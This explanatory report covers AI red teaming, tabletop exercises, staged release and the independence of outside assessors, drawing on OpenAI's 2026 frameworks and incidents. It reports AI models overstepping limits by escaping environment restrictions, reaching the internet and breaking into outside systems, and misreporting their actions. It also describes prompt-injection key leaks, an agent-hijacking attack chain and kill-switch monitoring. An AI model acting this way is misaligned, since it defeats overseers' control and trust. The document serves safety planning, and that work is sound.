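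OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case that soon followed, involving a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model got round the restrictions on its environment and posted the results on GitHub.

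A developer should complete red teaming and the first tabletop exercise before employees start using the system. That exercise needs a press officer, because a failure inside the company can appear on a public website within minutes.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes checks at an even earlier point. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A tabletop exercise could contribute to that documentation by showing who would stop the run.

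### The two and a half hours before a stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) contains a rule that is close to a complete contingency plan. If monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has a trigger, an action, a time limit and a default for when staff are unsure. But it makes three teams responsible, so each could wait for the others to act.

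On 20 September, a model in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that an automatic stop had failed, causing "confusion" about whether anyone should end the run. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the 30-minute rule applied to this alert. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

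In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once somebody stops the job, the software refuses its requests, even if the researcher's program keeps running. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the models also stop if the system itself breaks down.

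CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that Control Room shortens only the last step, carrying out the order to stop, because a person or a monitoring system must first decide to give it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. OpenAI says monitoring now stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, which should remove the need for a decision in clear cases, but staff still have to decide in ambiguous ones. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator could prepare them by announcing that the automatic stop has failed and asking who decides now.

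Control Room also covers only research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public services have separate systems for taking models down. A successful drill in the research stage would therefore not show that staff can stop the product customers use. The same design may not suit both research and public services, because researchers can wait for an afternoon if the stopping system breaks, but customers may have half-finished work on live systems.

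### What must be ready at each gate

The developer must fix some failures before the next stage, but a tested contingency plan is enough for others. A plan helps only if somebody notices the failure and can act before the harm becomes permanent. If the coding agent deletes a database, the customer notices and restores a backup. But if the agent leaks a key and tells the customer that it sent nothing, nobody knows to act in time, so the developer must fix the failure before letting anyone use the agent.

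The requirements for the coding agent might look like this.

| Gate | Findings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before employees use it | The known leak fails in repeat trials on the frozen version; the agent can't read keys to the company's own live systems | The engineer on call has cut internet access in a night-time drill |
| Before selected customers use it | A further week of new attacks has produced no leak | Staff have suspended the agent in a drill and can list every customer using a given package within an hour |
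| Before everyone uses it | The developer has repaired and retested failures from the earlier stages; testers with unlimited practice have attacked the agent again | Staff have repeated both drills at the expected number of sessions; monitoring catches at least 9 in 10 test leaks |

The last gate requires more red teaming because the public will include attackers. An attacker can plant an instruction without an account, but with one he can practise on the agent until the instruction works.

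The monitoring target comes from the earlier calculation, in which the developer needed to contain at least 80 percent of leaks. If monitoring catches 90 percent of leaks, up from 15 percent now, and staff contain 90 percent of those in time, the developer contains 81 percent overall.

Before a stage begins, and before anyone has promised customers a date, the developer should agree on the signals for advancing, holding or going back. The executive should advance only if every requirement is met. She should hold if a drill misses its time limit, monitoring falls short of its target or nobody can explain an alert, and she should hold by default if evidence is missing. If a real key leaks, the engineer on call cuts internet access first, and the executive then decides how far to go back. She could return the agent to employees only, or keep it available to customers but require their approval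 for every command.

### A quiet stage may prove little

Suppose employees start 20,000 sessions a month, and 1 in 10,000 involves a planted instruction, as assumed earlier. The agent would then encounter two such instructions a month. If the leak rate were at its upper bound of 0.1 percent, the company could expect one leak in about 40 years. A month without leaks among employees is therefore almost no evidence about this failure.

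The company would learn more from the selected customers, but perhaps not as much more as the managers think. At the same leak rate, it would expect 0.2 leaks a month, so three months would pass without a leak about 55 percent of the time. It would have to wait 15 months for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. After release to everyone, it would expect five in the first month.

A stage with no detected leaks is better at ruling out a much worse problem. If attackers had found wording that the agent obeys half the time, the leak rate could be as high as 1.25 percent, and the chance of no leaks in three months would be below one in a thousand. But the company has to notice the leaks, and if its monitoring caught only 15 percent of them, it would still have about a one in three chance of detecting none.

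The developer can learn faster by deliberately causing the rare event. During the employee stage, the red team could hide harmless instructions in internal repositories, with worthless keys for the agent to find. If 1 session in 20 contained such an instruction, the company would have 1,000 trials a month. If the agent still obeyed about 4 percent of them, it would try to send a key about 40 times, and the company could count how many attempts set off an alert. The company would also learn whether employees who don't know about the test report suspicious sessions. A small control team would have to know about it, as in the European bank tests.

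These trials show how well the company detects attacks the red team already knows, but not how often criminals will invent better ones. The behavior of selected customers also provides little evidence about this, since the developer chose them partly because it trusts them.

### When to repeat the whole sequence

Every test result applies to a particular version of the system, a particular group of users and the particular staff who respond. When one of these changes, the developer should repeat the work whose results are no longer reliable.

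| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or training that changes what the model can do | Everything: red teaming, the exercise, the drills and the risk estimate |
| A new power, such as installing code on live servers | Red teaming of that power, an exercise on the failures found, and a drill in withdrawing it |
| More customers of the same kind | The risk estimate, and drills at the higher number of sessions |
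| A new filter or approved address | The attacks that the change could affect |
| New staff on call, or new permissions | The drills |
| A newly published attack | A short round of red teaming, with an exercise only if the attack works |

By this rule, every stage of the GPT-2 release would have needed a full repeat of the sequence, because each introduced a new model. Moving the coding agent from employees to selected customers needs less than a full repeat, as long as the agent stays the same.

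Small changes can add up. Ten new approved addresses may each look harmless but together give the agent many ways to send out a key. So a developer also needs a fixed date for a full repeat, however small the changes have been. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes timetables for evaluations, which can take place during training and before and after deployment. A developer could put exercises and drills on the same timetable.

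### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra and its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, shows how much outsiders can learn about a gate. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a slowdown that went beyond the paused work on that model. The slowdown was partly a response to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

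The August statement is fairly specific about the controls on development. It says, for example, that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The statement sets a condition for restarting paused jobs but none for releasing Astra, so a reader can't tell what evidence would have prevented the release. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves that to OpenAI's judgement.

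On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

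According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also improved in that it gave up less often on hard tasks. This may be the same trade-off OpenAI had found in its long-running model, whose persistence also led it to look for ways around restrictions.

Holding the model back was sensible if the descriptions are accurate. Developers can't rely on users to report problems with an agent that misreports its actions, so many contingency plans would start late or not at all. But neither press account gives test scores, the level the model had to reach or the conditions for reconsidering its release. In 2019 OpenAI published more figures about its decision to release GPT-2 than these accounts contain about its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The public evidence on both Astra decisions concerns the models and their safeguards, and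 doesn't show whether anyone held a tabletop exercise.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to prepare almost all of its response before publishing them. It can still release in stages by first offering the model as a service on its own computers and publishing the weights later. It can reverse the release only during the service period, so the gate before publication should be the strictest.

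The red team should attack the model without its filters and try to train away its good behaviour, since anyone with a copy of the weights can do both. The Middlebury researchers did something similar when they trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. If a serious finding is manageable only because the developer could switch the model off, the developer shouldn't publish the weights.

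The exercise could begin with an altered copy of the model already spreading online. Participants would decide whom to warn, which websites to ask to remove the copy, and what help to offer the people it harms. They should prepare the warnings and any detection tools before publication. OpenAI released its detector with the largest GPT-2, although it recognised that people could study the detector to learn how to evade it.

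Withholding weights may delay others for only a limited time. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) warns that it is difficult to stop a model's capabilities from spreading widely. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full GPT-2 before it released that version. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also reproduced it. A developer that holds back a model for safety should therefore use the delay to prepare for copies made by others as well as for its own release.

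## Do the red team and the facilitator need to be independent?

The developer of the coding agent has so far done almost everything itself. Its employees attacked the agent, chose the scenario, led the discussion and reported to an executive who also wants the product to sell. They may have been honest, but customers can't check that, and the employees may not notice when they test a colleague's work less harshly. The usual answer is to bring in outsiders, but how much that helps depends on which decisions they get to make.

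### Six questions about independence

A red team's independence depends on who selects the testers, who pays them, who sets the scope, who grants access, who receives the full report and who may publish. A team can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which this non-profit research lab will examine OpenAI's internal safety tests. The table compares this arrangement with the coding agent's red team and with outside testers in TIBER-EU, the European test for banks.

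| Question | Coding agent's own red team | Outside testers at a European bank | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the testers? | The developer | The bank, within legal requirements | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Who pays? | The developer | The bank | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer | The bank, with the authority's approval | OpenAI and Transluce by agreement |
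| Who grants access? | The developer | The bank | OpenAI, which also decides on later requests |
| Who receives the full report? | The executive | The bank and the authority | OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board |
| Who may publish? | The developer | Nobody as a rule, since the reports are confidential | Transluce, after any redactions by OpenAI, and only about released models |

The bank pays its testers, but it can't hide their report from the public authority. Transluce takes no fee and will publish its findings, but OpenAI controls what it can see.

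Who receives a red team's report can matter more than who pays the team, although payment attracts the most suspicion because a firm that hopes for another contract may soften its findings. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a red team that covertly tested airport security and warned of weaknesses that terrorists could easily exploit. According to Zenko's *Red Team*, the agency's leaders ignored the findings. The team had access and was willing to report bad news, so a different source of pay would not have helped it much.

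### The terms for OpenAI's assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the resulting programme falls well short of that promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four organisations taking part.

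They will mostly study models during training and internal use rather than red-team a finished product, but a developer hiring a red team would face the same questions. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's announcement, and OpenAI's terms as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
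|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
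| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a broader assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI controls most of Apollo Research's access. It can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Similar restrictions could have kept the coding-agent exercise from revealing the missing permission. It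 came to light because the engineer on call was in the room, and a manager choosing interviewees might not have thought of him.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly told Boise State Public Radio that employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing. She also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

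If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This is a better route than Shane Jones had at Microsoft. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, whereas the test manager in a European bank test works for an outside authority and can declare the test invalid.

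The rules on publication give evaluators more freedom than the rules on access. Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce promises to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Readers will therefore know where evidence is missing, though not what it would have shown.

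Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, so the public can't use those results to judge a release before it happens. The board committee will still receive them.

OpenAI also wants time to repair problems before anyone publishes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company included this in September among seven principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense for a working attack, which criminals could copy, but less so for a finding that staff ignored an alarm, which would not help an attacker much.

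The November protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are required gaps between two roles, such as assessing a company and taking a job there. Without such a gap, an assessor who hopes to be hired by the company might avoid offending it. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts as well as for security. Screening could exclude people with ties to a competitor, but a developer could also use it to exclude people who are merely known to be difficult.

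Organisations can also have conflicts of interest. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing its methods for preventing covert misbehaviour, so it knows the subject well but may be assessing the results of work it took part in. thezvi relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. thezvi also points out that Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI's researchers, which is useful but different from an outside check.

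The agreements still improve on earlier practice in one respect, because Apollo and Transluce will now write their own reports. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". Apollo and Transluce can reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI largely decides what evidence those conclusions rest on. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, such as stopping a run on time after an alarm. A tabletop exercise and a drill would test that.

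### Outsiders and insiders on the red team

An employee who reports a serious failure may delay a colleague's product and her own bonus. An outsider has less to lose, unless the next contract depends on pleasing the same manager. Outsiders also bring skills that a developer may not have. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of deception, offensive hacking, long periods of independent work and the planning of laboratory experiments, a range that few teams could cover well.

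An internal red team for the coding agent knows where to look. It can read the source code, ask an engineer why the list of approved addresses contains a public website, and test a fix the day it is ready. An outside team may spend its first week getting accounts. When outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, they had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than that of human researchers.

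Insiders can also be blunt if a senior person wants them to be. Zenko describes the CIA's Red Cell, a team inside the agency that the director set up days after September 11 to tell him what others would not and to make senior officials uncomfortable. A developer can do the same by having its red team report to the executive who can stop the release, or to a board committee, without going through the head of engineering.

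If a developer can afford both an internal and an outside red team, it should have them work separately at first, because the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose the developer's own team finds 20 different failures in a coding agent, outsiders find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the internal team's failures. If they also found about half of all failures, their 15 imply a total of about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

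Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With red teams the estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy failures, which inflates the overlap. The method also stops working if the insiders show the outsiders their list first. The developer should therefore treat five as a sign that more failures exist, not as an upper limit.

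Articles 26 and 27 of DORA, the EU law behind the bank tests, let a financial firm use its own employees as testers if the authority approves. The authority must first verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest throughout the design and execution of the test. The firm must still buy its threat intelligence from an outside provider and hire outside testers for every third test. Banks large enough to count as "significant" under EU banking rules must use outside testers every time.

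DORA's conditions for testers address competence as well as independence. Testers need proven expertise in threat intelligence and red teaming, and they must hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. Outside testers also need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The ECB calls its own requirements for testers "deliberately stringent", because the tests could damage live systems.

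An AI developer could copy most of this, but not the rotation. A firm that tests every three years and hires outsiders for every third test may go nine years between outside tests, and an AI developer will replace its model many times in that period. It would do better to have outsiders attack the system at each gate, before any large increase in users or powers.

### Nuclear guards and mock attackers

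In the 2000s, Americans argued over whether one company should supply both the guards at nuclear plants and the mock attackers who tested them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the exercises in 2003, partly because the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose the security company Wackenhut to provide a trained attack force. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants.

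The GAO told a House subcommittee in September 2004 that this raised questions about the force's independence. If the attackers won, they would embarrass their own employer and perhaps cost it a contract. Wackenhut's record added to the suspicion, because the Department of Energy's inspector general had reported that January that its guards at a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, saw the attack scenarios before a 2003 test, which made the results unreliable.

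The NRC defended the arrangement by pointing out that its own staff planned the attacks and judged the results, that the attackers had separate management from the guards, and that nobody could take part in an attack on the plant where they normally worked. A full-time force was also likely to be more skilled than the people who had played the attackers before. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the exercises, but did not forbid a company from doing both jobs.

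The NRC's safeguards covered scope, judging and reporting, but Wackenhut still controlled how hard the attackers tried. That is difficult to supervise, because an observer can see that an attack failed but not how much effort went into it. The bias could also favor the attackers at plants guarded by a competitor, where Wackenhut might gain from a convincing win. Even if nobody cheated, results were harder to compare between plants.

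AI developers can have the same problem when they hire a firm that sells safety filters to attack a product that uses those filters. The simplest answer is to use another firm. If no other firm has the skill, the developer can check how hard the testers try by giving them a version with a failure the developer already knows about. For the coding agent, that could be the version before the repair. If the testers spend a week on it without finding the leak, they either didn't try hard or didn't look in the right place.

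### Irregular and the open test environments

A separate company can also make serious mistakes, as happened in 2026 with Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs tests for AI developers. OpenAI had listed the firm, under its former name Pattern Labs, among the "independent third party labs" in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. Some of Irregular's test environments were open to the internet when they should have been closed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to an ITPro report that names Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

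Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic said its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cyber-security tests dating back to April. The models were supposed to attack imitation targets.

Irregular's independence did not cause or prevent this mistake. An outside firm has fewer reasons to hide a model's failures, but that does not make its engineers better at configuring a network. Several competing developers also relied on Irregular, so a weakness in its work could affect more than one of them. Three developers using their own internal teams would probably have made different mistakes at different times.

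A developer remains responsible for what its model does during a test, even if someone else runs the test. Before the outside team starts on the coding agent, the developer's engineers should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and somebody should watch the outgoing traffic throughout the test. The test also needs a contingency plan, and the contract should specify who stops the test if the agent reaches a real system.

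### The facilitator's powers

A facilitator needs independence because she can influence the result by choosing the scenario, ruling on what happens when participants act, and writing the report. These reasons differ from those for the red team, which looks for failures in the system.

For example, the facilitator could replace the leaked keys with a failure that the developer already handles well. When the head of engineering cuts internet access, she could announce that the cut worked immediately, so nobody would ask who has permission to do it at three in the morning. Or she could record that "the group discussed escalation procedures", which would be true but omit the important details. A facilitator who reports to the product manager has some reason to do each of these.

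Emergency planners divide these powers by keeping the evaluator separate from both the facilitator and the participants, so that somebody with no decisions to defend records what happened. The evaluator doesn't have to be an outsider and can come from another department, although she may still work for the same chief executive. People who helped plan the exercise should not be players, because they know what is coming.

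### Millennium Challenge 2002

The power to rule on outcomes became controversial in Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that US Joint Forces Command held to test new ways of fighting. It combined computer simulation with live troops, involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red side and launched an early surprise attack that sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The controllers restored the ships and the game continued.

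Van Riper complained that the controllers then restricted his forces so heavily that the American side was bound to win. He stepped down partway through and objected to any claim that the exercise had validated the new methods. He thought the command had scripted the result and planned to present it as evidence.

Senior officers answered that the game had purposes besides finding a winner. Live troops were available only for a limited time, and they had to practise landings and other operations that would have made no sense after the fleet had sunk. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that restoring the lost forces allowed nearly two more weeks of experiments, when people would otherwise have sat idle. The command's deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, denied that anybody had rigged the results.

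The command's final report acknowledged that the limits on the red side had ended up scripting the outcome. Zenko lists the game among failures or misapplications of red teaming. Even so, the officers were right that a restart can be sensible. To move the discussion on, the facilitator of the coding-agent exercise did something similar when she announced that both managers had agreed to cut internet access.

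How the organisers treat the first result matters most. The facilitator of the coding-agent exercise recorded that nobody on duty could cut internet access, and the developer changed its plan. If she had recorded only that the company cut access and warned its customers, the report would have described a success that depended on her ruling. An evaluator should therefore log every ruling that rescues the participants, with the reason, and the report should never count what follows as evidence that the plan works.

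Joint Forces Command ran the game and reported on it, and it also had a stake in the methods it was testing. A developer can easily avoid this by having people who didn't write the contingency plan facilitate the exercise and write the report.

### Should the red team facilitate its own findings?

The red team knows the attack best and can answer technical questions immediately, and a small developer may have nobody else with time to facilitate. But the facilitator has to rule on disputes about the red team's findings, and a red-team leader would be ruling on her own work. If the head of engineering objects that the repair would have held, she may defend the attack instead of helping the group decide what to do. The engineers who built the repair may also see the session as a second attack on them.

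A facilitator who served on the red team may also favour its most ingenious attack as the scenario, because the team is likely to be proudest of it. But the managers may learn more from an ordinary failure that nobody would notice for a week.

A tabletop works better when the red-team member attends as an expert witness, as in the coding-agent exercise, and somebody else facilitates. She can explain which steps in the scenario the team observed and which it assumed, and the facilitator decides how the story continues. If a small team has nobody else to facilitate, at least the evaluator should come from outside the team, and participants should be able to add written objections to the report.

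### Candour, secrecy and the courts

Participants may speak more freely in front of an outside facilitator who has no influence over their promotion, but they may also hold back because they don't know where her notes will go. With an insider, they may worry instead about her influence on their careers, especially if they will be working with her the following week. Outside facilitators can help by agreeing before the session that the report will attribute gaps to roles and procedures, without quoting individuals.

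According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees, including those at other companies, more careful about what they tell outsiders. A developer should therefore state in writing what participants may tell an outside facilitator or red team.

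Every outsider also adds to the risk of a leak. The facilitator needs the scenario, the contingency plan and the list of who has which permissions, all of which an attacker would find useful, but not the wording of the planted instruction. An outside red team needs such details, so it should work on the developer's own computers where possible, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI.

After-action reports also create legal risk. A good report might record that nobody on duty could cut internet access for three hours. If the agent leaks customers' keys a month later, the customers' lawyers will want that report. Developers have reason to take this risk seriously. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

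In the United States, companies often ask a lawyer to commission sensitive reports, hoping that legal privilege will keep the reports out of court, but this doesn't always work. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing, because it judged that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

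A developer would find it hard to present an exercise before release as preparation for a lawsuit, since nothing has yet gone wrong. A confidentiality agreement with the facilitator won't normally override a court order either. The developer should take legal advice before the exercise and assume that a judge may read the report.

The worst response would be to write nothing down, because the night shift can't follow a contingency plan that only the managers remember, and no one can check whether a correction happened. A report that records a gap, an owner and a date is less damaging in court if it also records a later successful drill. It is most damaging when the company recorded the gap and released the product without closing it, and in that case the customers have a fair complaint.

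### Four arrangements

A developer can combine internal and outside red teams and facilitators in four ways.

| Red team | Facilitator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal | Fast and cheap; the team can repeat it after every change | Shared blind spots, and pressure to protect the release date |
| Outside | Internal | New attacks, and a facilitator who knows how the company really works | Managers can still choose an easy scenario or soften the report |
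| Internal | Outside | Deep knowledge of the system; junior staff may find it easier to contradict managers | The exercise inherits whatever the internal team missed |
| Outside | Outside | Less influence from the developer on findings and rulings | Slow and expensive; outsiders may misunderstand the system or the company |

For the coding agent's first release, to employees, an internal red team and facilitator are good enough. Few people can be hurt, and the agent still changes every week, so outsiders' results would soon be out of date. The facilitator should come from a department with no stake in the launch, such as internal audit, and the red team should be able to take a serious finding directly to the executive.

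The developer should bring in an outside red team for the extra week of new attacks before selected customers join. If it can afford only one kind of outsider, it should usually choose the red team. An assertive employee can ask who has permission to act at three in the morning, but she can't facilitate a discussion of a failure that nobody has found. In a company where people don't contradict the boss, however, an outside facilitator may be more useful than another list of attacks that the managers will explain away.

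Before general release, outsiders should serve as both red team and facilitator, and the internal red team should keep working alongside them. At this stage the people at risk include many who never agreed to test the system, and the developer has the most money depending on a favourable result. The developer should pay the outsiders a fixed fee whatever they find, and let them explain publicly what they could not examine. The outside evaluator should send her report to the board and the executive at the same time. Even with these measures, the developer still chooses the outsiders and can ignore what they report.

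## Do AI developers do this now, and does any rule require it?

AI developers publish a lot about red teaming but very little about tabletop exercises. In 2023, OpenAI promised yearly safety drills. It gave them a lower priority in 2025, but confirmed in October 2026 that its teams talk through possible emergencies. Its published safety frameworks don't require these discussions to use a red team's findings as the scenario. The European and Californian rules that apply to OpenAI cover risk assessment and incident reporting, but the company's account of how it complies with them includes no exercises.

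### What OpenAI publishes about red teaming

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers spent several months attacking successive versions of the model. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI sometimes describes individual findings too. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later red-teamed the released product. It found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could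 have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites.

The CAISI finding would have made a good scenario for a tabletop exercise. Engineers can repair flaws like these, but if criminals found the next pair first, the company would also have to decide whether to end every open session and whether to warn the other websites.

### The yearly drill that OpenAI promised

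OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced "safety drills" for fast-moving emergencies. The company wanted staff to build "muscle memory" by working out and practising the right default responses to foreseeable scenarios. It also wanted to know how those responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. The Safety Advisory Group would call for drills, with at least one a year recommended, and the Preparedness team would manage them.

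This was a good reason to hold drills, because attacking a model can't show whether a manager will delay a shutdown while an important customer is waiting. But the commitment was loose, since the yearly minimum was only a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders had the final say unless the board overruled them. The framework also didn't link the drills to red-team findings or require the company to publish the results.

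One of the framework's two worked examples resembles a tabletop scenario. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. The team now forecasts that the cybersecurity risk will reach the critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training, and asks for an urgent review. The advisory group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees, so training cannot continue until the company has sufficient safeguards, a decision the board lets stand.

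Everyone in the example agrees at every step, so the example explains the procedure but doesn't test it. A facilitator could test it by having the chief executive doubt the forecast, or by announcing that a competitor is launching a similar model that afternoon.

In the second version of the framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI kept the urgent review but listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes, explaining that it was moving to "a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming" and assessing its safeguards. OpenAI also loosened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it had said independent auditors would check its risk evaluations, but the 2025 version provides for outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

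OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under the plan, the first sign of an incident may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams, which investigate and contain it. OpenAI also determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities, and may hold a retrospective to record lessons and deal with unfinished tasks.

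An exercise writer could take several injects from that description, but it doesn't mention any exercise or drill or identify who may order a shutdown. Its only mention of time limits is a reference to legal reporting deadlines. OpenAI published only a summary, so the internal plan may cover these points.

| OpenAI document | Exercises | Urgent decisions | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, December 2023 | Safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year | Urgent review by the Safety Advisory Group | Independent audits of risk evaluations |
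| *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 | Drills given lower priority | Urgent review kept | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is available |
| *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | None mentioned | Incident response plan | Outside experts may contribute |
| Statement on pacing development, August 2026 | None mentioned | Staff pause flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations |

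OpenAI could restore the drills in the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that it announced in August 2026. Much of the current document dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and OpenAI said the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. The company still used the framework's risk levels on 5 November, when it rated its new model GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

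### Can continuous red teaming replace drills?

OpenAI had a reasonable case for the change, because a yearly drill tests one group of people on one day, and the company may replace its model several times before the next one. Continuous red teaming can keep up with new models. By November 2026, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attacking its research environment around the clock or close to it, trying to reach the internet or contact other agents the company had isolated them from.

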